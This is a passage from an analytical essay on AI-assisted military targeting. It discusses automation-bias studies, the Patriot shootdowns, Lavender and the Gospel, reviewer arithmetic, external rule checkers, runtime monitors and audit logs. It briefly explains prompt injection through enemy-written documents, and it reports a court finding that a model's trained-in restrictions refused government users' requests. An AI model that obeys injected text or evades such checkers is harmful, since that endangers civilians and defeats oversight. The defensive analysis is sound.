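Participants gave a first answer and then, except in a control condition, received advice that they could accept or ignore in their final answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the text described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The table covers AI advice on the easier tasks, where participants could check the answer themselves.

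| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages in the table are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

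Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but no less averse to algorithms. The second half of that conclusion is shaky. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But the table has 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets doing five easier tasks each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. The table therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right at first, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice, and the 44% would greatly overstate distrust.

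The finding on automation bias is more reliable because it counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. But the two groups differed in skill as well as training. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. Adjusting for practice scores only partly solves this problem.

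Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the text described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which is a reasonable description of the cadets' attitude, but the "extensively tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one. A headquarters could probably make its reviewers more compliant by telling them that a system had passed its tests, whether or not those tests resembled the war they were fighting.

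Several limits affect how far these findings apply to targeting. The surveys took place three years apart, before and after ChatGPT's release, and the comparison cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets are not experienced officers, and their reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. They faced no pressure from people waiting for them to approve a strike. The design measured only errors of commission, and participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas reviewers working through a list of nominations usually do not.

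### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries supervised a largely automatic system under extreme time pressure. That March, one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight matched the very broad criteria for one. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace to check against their own screen.

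The crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking him. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur at least once.

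The Tornado's crew died although the operators had every right to refuse to fire. The operators lacked time, a second source and training in how the system fails. They had an excuse that a targeting cell usually lacks, since a real missile would have killed people if they had waited. A cell considering a warehouse on a target list seldom has to decide within a minute.

### Lavender and the Gospel

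Reports from Gaza describe even shorter reviews, although no incoming missile forced a quick decision. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Four of them said it marked about 37,000 people.

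About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that he spent 20 seconds on each person, handled dozens a day and checked only that the target was a man. An estimate of the harm to bystanders still followed this check. He called his contribution "a stamp of approval". He also said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets, and that on days with too few, it attacked people with lower scores. On broader settings, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

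The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, has claimed that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets. The military credits the Gospel with identifying targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

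The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account of Lavender in a reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

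Officers may not have followed the directive, so the reply does not settle how they behaved. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained a recording and slides of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the army's AI centre described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and choosing a threshold. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to the Post.

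Sources for The Washington Post described more varied lengths of review, from three minutes to five hours per recommendation. But they also said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier described attacks with no corroboration, and another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. Kahn and colleagues cite the investigation as a sign that the early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that such reviews were not the rule everywhere.

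The 10% error rate is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. If it held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. But the sample check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which isn't the same as being a lawful target, and a rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply at a lower one. A source who worked with the data scientists said the training data included civil defence workers, so the system may have learned to look for civilians too. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

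Nobody outside the military has examined the system. There is no public count of how many of the 37,000 people were attacked by Israeli forces, or of how many officers reviewed targets as B. did. The sources also don't fully agree. One told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war.

### How much a review can achieve

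The earlier example had 585 nominations, of which 90 were correct and 495 false. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all of them in 3.25 hours. At 15 minutes each, the work would take about 146 hours, or more than 18 eight-hour days.

Suppose good reviewers approve 95% of the correct nominations and only 20% of the false ones. On average, they would approve 85.5 correct nominations and 99 false ones. They would catch 396 errors, but about 54% of the attacks they authorised would still be against false targets. To reduce that share to 10%, they would have to approve less than 2% of the false nominations.

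This calculation assumes that a reviewer has the same chance of catching every false nomination, but a reviewer who sees the same records as the machine tends to miss the same errors. Suppose 150 of the 495 false nominations come from outdated records that the reviewers also rely on. The reviewers approve 95% of these, because the files look sound, and 20% of the other 345. About 71% of the approved targets are then false.

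Adding a second reviewer, with the same habits and the same records, gives these results:

| False share of approved targets | Each false nomination equally easy to catch | 150 false nominations rest on shared bad records |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 54% | 71% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 20% | 65% |

A second reviewer is very valuable if their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If both reviewers rely on the same records, nearly all of the 150 bad files pass both reviews, much as the Minab school's outdated entry went uncorrected through several reviews.

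### Remedies

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. They would get the video and documents without the yellow box, the label or the score, and write down whether the site looks military, civilian or unclear. They would then see the nomination, and if they changed their mind, they would have to note which piece of evidence changed it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs with 199 people in 2021. Some interfaces made participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these interfaces than when the advice was displayed immediately with an explanation. They also liked the more effective designs least, so users will probably press for their removal. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists.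 Those who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. When most nominations are false, extra disagreement is mostly beneficial. The reluctance to consult a colleague is a reason to make the second opinion compulsory.

Requiring independent confirmation deals directly with shared errors. Before anyone can approve a nomination, a person has to find support for it in a source that neither the model nor its database supplied. For a building, that could be a public directory or fresh daylight imagery of the entrance. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify the output independently. The rule's weakness is that somebody can relax it. If the Post's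 sources are right, the Israeli requirement of two human sources disappeared in some units just as the number of nominations rose sharply.

The evidence for adding a second reviewer is disappointing. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews made as many errors of omission and commission as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. If a headquarters appoints a second reviewer, that person should not see the first verdict and should start from different sources.

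A cap on daily nominations protects the time that all the other remedies need. The cap is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each can concentrate in a day, divided by the minimum time per nomination. Four reviewers who each work for six hours at 15 minutes per case can handle 96 nominations a day, so the 585 would take them a little over six days. Nominations above the cap would wait or expire rather than go to a faster queue.

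The evidence for caps is indirect, consisting mainly of accounts of what happened without one, such as B.'s unit lowering its threshold to keep the bombers busy. Commanders will object that a cap gives up the speed they bought the software for, and that an enemy without one will strike first. This objection is strong for missiles about to launch, which a cap could exempt, but much weaker for suspected junior militants asleep at home. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed, and that they should agree now on which judgements should remain human. A headquarters that rejects a cap still has to choose which checks to drop, and it would be better to make that choice openly than to leave it to whoever is on shift.

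None of these measures helps a reviewer who is afraid to reject a nomination. According to the Post's investigation, the Israeli signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, once let junior analysts bypass their bosses to warn senior commanders, and former leaders believe its emphasis on technology eroded this habit. Reviewers need a similar way to reach senior commanders. A headquarters can also make rejecting a nomination as quick as approving it, and keep approval counts out of performance reports. It can then run exercises with known false nominations to see whether reviewers reject them.

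### The reply that people also err

Supporters of these systems point out that the alternative is human judgement, which also has a poor record. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, the cause was the rules people had set, not malfunctioning machines. The number of bystanders that commanders were prepared to kill, for instance, was a human decision.

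This is a good argument against comparing software with a perfect analyst, but a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Kohavi's figures for output are 50 targets a year by hand and 100 a day with the software. If, for illustration, analysts were wrong about 20% of targets by hand and 10% with the software, they would make 10 errors a year by hand and 10 a day with the software.

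Defenders can answer that the same output includes 90 lawful targets a day. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America also told the Post that speed would shorten the war and reduce casualties. That may be true of some wars, but the war in Gaza had already lasted 14 months when he was quoted. In Somalia, Shabibi found no evidence that early targeting software had reduced harm.

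Human and machine errors also differ in how they spread. Tired analysts make scattered mistakes, which a less tired colleague may catch. A flaw in a model affects every similar case until someone finds it, but a single correction can then fix them all. Software could therefore eventually make fewer errors than the analysts it assists, provided that someone looks for its flaws and has the authority to suspend its use while doing so.

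## Hard limits on what the system may recommend or do

Reviewers miss errors when they are tired or when their superiors want more targets. A hard limit does not depend on anyone staying alert, because a separate mechanism enforces it and the recommending model cannot override it. However, the mechanism is rigid because it can apply only rules written in advance, and only to recorded facts.

### Limits inside the model and limits outside it

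Developers can restrict a language model without building anything around it, either by training it to refuse certain requests or by adding an instruction such as "never propose a hospital" to the text it receives. Both methods make forbidden answers less likely but don't rule them out. The model may misread the situation, or follow an instruction hidden in a document it is summarising, which security researchers call prompt injection. Prompt injection is especially worrying in targeting because the enemy wrote some of the documents.

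A limit outside the model, such as a no-strike filter, still applies even if the model follows none of its instructions. Training the model is still worthwhile because it reduces bad proposals, including those no written rule covers.

A hard limit constrains the model, but an officer with the right password can still widen the permitted area or switch the program off. A headquarters can make this harder by requiring two people who are not responsible for the number of targets to approve any change to the rules.

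### What a limit can restrict

The rules in this table are illustrations, and the numbers are invented.

| What the limit restricts | Example of a rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protected places | No nominations within 150 metres of a listed hospital or school | The site is missing from the list |
| Protected persons | No nominations of registered medical or relief workers | The register is incomplete, or the system has confused two people |
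| Area | Nominations only inside a boundary that the commander drew | The target's coordinates are wrong |
| Duration | Every nomination expires after 12 hours | Staff renew nominations without looking at them again |
| Target class | Military vehicles and weapons, but never individual people | The model assigns the wrong class |
| Age of data | The newest observation is less than six hours old | A fresh image of the roof does not show who is inside |
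| Expected civilian harm | Estimates above two deaths go to a higher commander | The estimate is too low |
| Number of nominations | No more than 96 a day | Commanders raise the cap when they want more targets |
| Commands to weapons | Only the fire-control program can send them | Someone connects another program to save time |

Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on area and duration for weapons, and the same limits would apply to recommendations. A checking program can establish some of the facts in the table by itself, such as the time and the number of nominations so far, but for others it relies on the model it is supposed to restrain. For example, if the model labels an ambulance a military truck, a rule that permits only military vehicles as targets will not protect the ambulance.

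The limit on commands to weapons keeps a decision-support system from becoming an autonomous weapon system. Engineers can enforce it with digital signatures. The fire-control program signs a command with a secret key only after an authorised person has approved the attack, and the weapon rejects any command without a valid signature. The recommending model does not have the key, so it cannot fire the weapon even if it produces a correctly worded order.

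### How an external checker works

A checker should be simple enough for one engineer to read in full. It contains no machine learning, and it runs on a computer that the recommending model cannot alter. It handles a nomination in these steps:

1. The model submits the nomination as a form with fixed fields, such as position, target class and time of the last observation. The checker ignores any accompanying prose, so a persuasive paragraph cannot influence it.
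2. The checker gets as many facts as it can from elsewhere. It reads the time from its own clock and the protected places from the current no-strike list, not from the model's copy.
3. It looks for missing data. If a required field is empty, it refuses the nomination.
4. It tests the nomination against each rule. Breaking some rules leads to refusal. Breaking others sends the nomination to a more senior commander.
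5. If the nomination breaks no rule, the checker signs it and passes it to the human reviewer. The target list accepts only signed nominations.
6. It repeats the test when someone approves the attack and again just before the attack begins, because the list, the target's position or the age of the data may have changed.

The rule about missing data matters because software often treats an empty field as zero, so a missing estimate of civilian deaths would look like a forecast that no civilians will die. But refusal can also be dangerous. A Patriot crew may die if it cannot fire at a real missile because one field is empty, so defences against incoming missiles need a different rule, such as an immediate alert to the crew.

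Passing the checker means only that a nomination broke none of the written rules. The screen should display exactly that, because a green tick could easily lead a reviewer to believe the software has confirmed a lawful target.

### One nomination and five rules

Suppose a model nominates a house at 7 Mill Lane, in the fictional town of Marrin, as a command post. A checker with five rules might look like this in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program:

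```
check(nomination n):
    if any required field of n is empty:
        return REFUSE

    Rule 1: if n.position is outside the approved area:
        return REFUSE
    Rule 2: if n.class is not a permitted target class:
        return REFUSE
    Rule 3: if time_now - n.last_observed > 6 hours:
        return REFUSE
    Rule 4: for each site on the no-strike list:
        if distance(n.position, site) <= 150 m + n.position_error:
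            return REFUSE
    Rule 5: if n.civilian_deaths_upper_estimate > 2:
        return REFER to higher commander

    return PASS to human reviewer
```

The checker obtains these results:

| Rule | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Area | The house is 2 km inside the boundary | Pass |
| 2. Target class | "Command post" is a permitted class | Pass |
| 3. Age of data | A drone saw the house 1 hour and 50 minutes ago | Pass |
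| 4. Protected places | The nearest listed site is a school 420 m away; the minimum is 165 m, including 15 m for position error | Pass |
| 5. Civilian harm | The upper estimate is two deaths | Pass |

Three weeks earlier, volunteers had opened a clinic on the ground floor. Nobody added it to the no-strike list, so the Rule 4 check of the house against every listed site found no problem. The missing entry also defeated Rule 5, which looks independent of Rule 4. The software that estimated civilian deaths assumed an ordinary house with a few residents, when about 20 patients and staff were inside.

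A more accurate no-strike list would help, as would a second list from a source that does not use the military database, such as a health ministry or relief organisations. Engineers could also add a sixth rule that refers any building whose use no independent source has confirmed in the past 30 days. An unlisted building would then count as unknown instead of unprotected, which might have stopped the strike on the Minab school. The rule would also delay strikes on many genuine targets, because few buildings in a war zone have a recent confirmation.

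Even a complete no-strike list protects only the places that belong on it. In the earlier example, 495 of 585 nominations were false. Suppose 60 of the false ones were protected places and the list contained 54 of them. The checker would block those 54, which is worth doing. But 441 of the remaining 531 nominations would still be false, so the share of false nominations would fall only from 85% to 83%. Most of the people at risk would be in ordinary houses and vehicles, which no register covers.

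### Runtime assurance and formal proof

Engineers in other fields have long put a simple monitor around a complicated program, an approach now called runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify fully;
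- a basic controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to trust;
- a monitor, which normally lets the advanced controller run and switches to the basic one before the system reaches a state from which the basic one could no longer keep it safe.

The monitor has to switch early enough. Take a surveillance drone that must not cross a boundary. It flies towards the boundary at speed v, the monitor checks its position every t seconds, and the basic controller can slow it down at a rate a. The monitor must intervene when the remaining distance falls to

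d = v × t + v² / (2a)

The first term is the distance the drone may cover before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. At 20 metres per second, with a check every half second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, d is 10 + 50, or 60 metres. If the monitor triggered braking only when the drone reached the line, the drone would always cross it.

Aircraft already use this approach. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic system that takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots.

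Simplex suits decision support in one respect. The system can fall back safely by withholding the nomination, whereas a drone in flight needs somewhere safe to go. But the monitor also needs a safety condition that it can measure, such as height above the ground. No instrument measures whether the people in a house are combatants, so the monitor can enforce a boundary or a time limit much more reliably than it can enforce the law.

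Because the monitor is small, engineers can go beyond testing and prove mathematically that it follows its rules. This is called formal verification. Testing covers only the cases that someone tried, whereas a proof covers every possible input. For Rule 4, the engineers would prove the following statement for every nomination n and every no-strike list L:

If check(n, L) = PASS, then distance(n, s) > 150 m + error(n) for every site s in L.

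Such proofs are feasible for small programs. In 2009, Australian researchers completed one for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof and its tools took roughly 20 person-years. Engineers in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later used seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional hackers had full access to one part of its onboard computer but failed to reach the flight controls. This is good evidence that engineers can keep a compromised model away from a weapon's controls, at least on a system built for this purpose.

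The proof for Rule 4 would hold for the house on Mill Lane, although the result was wrong, because the clinic was not in the list L. A proof also assumes that the hardware works and that the coordinates are correct. Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks with a few hundred artificial neurons, but a language model has billions of adjustable values, and nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a civilian. It therefore makes sense to verify the checker and keep treating the model as untrustworthy.

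### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an early checker for lethal force, designed for robots that would select targets themselves. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. It stood between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposed an attack.

Permission to fire was off by default. The governor checked each proposed attack against prohibitions that Arkin derived from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocked it if it violated any of them. It then checked for an order that required an attack on this kind of target, since the absence of a prohibition was not a sufficient reason to kill. If there was such an order, the governor searched for a weapon and firing position that kept expected civilian harm acceptable relative to the target's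 military importance. The robot held its fire unless this search succeeded.

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulations. One recreated a 2006 event in which an American drone found Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral in an Afghan cemetery and American forces decided not to attack. The simulated aircraft also held its fire, because its rules prohibited attacks on cemeteries.

Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, objected that no sensor could reliably tell civilians from combatants. Target identification was the weakest part of the design. The simulated governor received the identity of each target as an input, so the simulations tested whether it followed its rules, not whether it could identify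 targets correctly. If a robot had mistaken mourners in an open field for fighters, the cemetery rule would not have stopped it from firing.

The order of the governor's tests still makes sense for decision support. A checker can require that each nomination has a positive reason and violates no prohibition.

### Why fixed rules cannot replace legal judgement

Fixed rules can enforce parts of the law, but distinction and proportionality require judgements that depend on context. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected immediately, perhaps without any change that a camera can detect. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to launch attacks, but normally only after they ignore a warning.

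A rule that never allows the system to nominate a hospital is stricter than the law. Commanders may object that the rule gives the enemy a safe place to fire from. But they can handle that rare case outside the system, with fresh evidence and a decision by a senior commander, so the software doesn't need to propose hospitals. The rule also needs to reach everyone involved in the attack. In 2015, American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz even though it was on the no-strike list.

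Proportionality is harder to express as a rule, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. An attack expected to kill two civilians might be lawful if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a city and unlawful if it is a parked supply truck. A designer could assign points to each type of target, but this would only hide a moral judgement the designer made months earlier without knowing the circumstances.

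Fixed rules work best as outer limits. They can block nominations that nobody should consider, but a person must still apply the law to the rest.

### A ceiling on expected civilian deaths

For decades, armed forces have used a numerical boundary called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level of command. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the American broadcaster CBS that the number was then 30. The president or the defense secretary had to decide on any strike expected to kill that many civilians or more. In Garlasco's account, an attack on Saddam Hussein expected to kill up to 29 people was not a problem.

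His remark illustrates the main criticism of such numbers. Officers can come to treat a ceiling as an allowance and stop discussing a strike once the estimate falls just below it. A ceiling also gives planners a reason to prefer assumptions that produce a lower estimate. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Israeli commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the Gaza war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. If these accounts are accurate, the numbers worked as permissions. The IDF says it assesses the proportionality of each strike individually.

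Defenders of the ceiling reply that it only determines who decides. A strike below it must still be proportionate, and a strike above it receives more senior attention than it would without a ceiling. That is how the rule is supposed to work. An armed force can check whether it does by counting how often commanders reject a strike as disproportionate when its estimate is below the ceiling. If they never do, they are treating the ceiling as permission to strike.

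Two features of decision-support systems make an ordinary ceiling less protective. A standard estimate counts the people near the target and assumes that the target itself is military. If the nomination is false, the people in the target are civilians too. Let B be the expected deaths among bystanders, T the expected deaths among the people in the target, and q the probability that the nomination is correct. The expected number of civilian deaths is then

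B + (1 − q) × T

Suppose a strike on a vehicle would kill all four people inside and one bystander. If 55% of similar nominations are correct, the expected number of civilian deaths is 1 + 0.45 × 4, or 2.8. The standard estimate is one, because it counts only the bystander. If a junior commander can approve strikes with up to two expected civilian deaths, the decision would stay with that commander under the standard estimate but go to a senior commander under the corrected one. The correction should not replace the duty to verify the target, because a 55% chance of being right is hardly a sound basis for an attack.

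A ceiling on expected civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. If each strike is expected to kill one civilian, 340 strikes in a day would be expected to kill 340, even though every strike is below a ceiling of two. A checker could keep a running total and refer further nominations to a higher commander once the total passes a set level. That commander would have to consider the campaign as a whole, which nobody does when each strike passes the check separately.

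### Limits set by a supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that builds a model may also want to limit how an armed force uses it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account of Anthropic's attempt to do so. American defence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, and demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

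Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. He accepted that the military makes military decisions. He said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

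Neither condition was a hard limit. The court describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government version of Claude had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. If a military unit had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the only technical obstacle on Anthropic's side would have been whatever tendency to refuse the company had trained into the model.

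On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its model. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. The next day, American forces reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran.

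The government bases its case on the chain of command, because elected leaders and the officers under them answer for the use of force and a company does not. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its conditions. A commander would understandably reject that arrangement. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the related argument that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

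This is a good argument against letting a supplier decide during an operation, but a weaker one against a condition that both sides know before they sign, because the Pentagon can then choose another supplier, as Hegseth himself pointed out. An engineer also learns very little from "all lawful uses", which leaves every judgement about distinction and proportionality to the people using the system and adds none of the rules that a checker could enforce.

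### What the courts decided

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against the company. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the first law, written to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

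The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. It noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

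The majority did not accuse the company of bad intentions and said the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges could therefore accept Lin's finding that the other law requires a bad motive and still rule for the Pentagon. Henderson thought both laws require malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

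The evidence for the risk was fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, so the court relied on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. According to Lin's order, the refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them.

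The majority's concern is reasonable as an engineering matter, however. Nobody can predict exactly when a model will apply a restriction that its developer trained into it, and an unexpected refusal could endanger soldiers. This unpredictability makes trained-in restrictions a poor safeguard. But as Amodei argued, it also makes the model a poor choice for autonomous attacks, because nobody can predict exactly when it will misidentify a house.

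A limit in an external checker avoids much of this conflict, because the armed force can read the rule, test it and change it openly. It also fits NSPM-11, whose clause against disabling or altering AI systems is aimed at companies and leaves the military free to limit its own systems. The clause also does not clearly forbid a restriction that a company discloses before delivery. Anthropic could not disable or alter Claude in military use, at least on the evidence in Lin's court, but the clause could matter for models that suppliers run on their own servers.

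The appeal ruling may still discourage suppliers from adding safeguards. On 20 October, 17 former national-security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, warned the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to such a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their brief. The Pentagon can answer that it wants to choose the safeguards itself, but this would be more convincing if it published the limits it has chosen.

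On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not yet decided, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere.

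Anthropic's conditions cover autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. A decision-support system that ranks targets for a human to approve is neither, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not limit what such a system may nominate.

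## Records that allow a decision to be audited

Anthropic could not see what the armed forces asked Claude to do, so if Claude contributed to a wrongful strike, only the armed forces' own records could show how. Those records may not exist. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon was asked whether AI had played a part in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine this.

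An audit log should let an investigator answer four questions about a strike:

- What did the system recommend?
- On what evidence?
- What did the person who decided see?
- Would the outcome have differed without the recommendation?

### What to record

The table shows a record for Warehouse 12, the fictional building in Marrin from the explanation sheet. Here the reviewer rejects the nomination.

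| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Nomination | 4 March, 07:32. No earlier nomination of this building |
| Sources and their age | The model used a night video (almost 8 hours old) and an intercepted call (two days old). The log holds copies of both |
| Versions | Model 4.2; rule set 31; no-strike list of 4 March, 06:00 |
| Score and threshold | 0.74; threshold 0.60. The operations chief lowered it from 0.70 on 1 March |
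| Explanation shown | An image of the sheet exactly as the reviewer saw it |
| Time on screen | Sheet open for 6 minutes 40 seconds. The reviewer played both videos but did not open the town register |
| Decision and reason | Reviewer 14 rejected it at 07:41: "People queuing with handcarts, looks like food distribution" |
| Later cancellation | None, because no attack followed |
| Observed result | 6 March: a relief agency confirms that the building stores flour |

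The log needs an image of the screen because software that rebuilds the page a year later may use a different layout or newer data. It also needs the rule version because, if engineers have since tightened a rule, an investigator who tests the nomination against the current rules will wrongly conclude that the checker should have blocked it.

Time on screen is a weak measure of attention, because a reviewer who knows that this time is logged can leave a page open without reading it. A list of the items the reviewer opened is harder to fake and more informative, although it can't show whether they understood what they saw.

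### Why rejected nominations belong in the log

Auditors need records of rejected nominations as well as approved ones. Without the rejections, they cannot distinguish an officer who approved 90 of 92 nominations, and so rejected almost none, from one who approved 90 of 585.

Recording rejections also makes repeated nominations visible. Suppose the system nominates Warehouse 12 again that afternoon, under a new number, and a different reviewer approves it. If the log holds only approvals, an investigator sees one unremarkable decision. If it also includes the morning's rejection, the investigator can ask why nobody told the afternoon reviewer about the queue.

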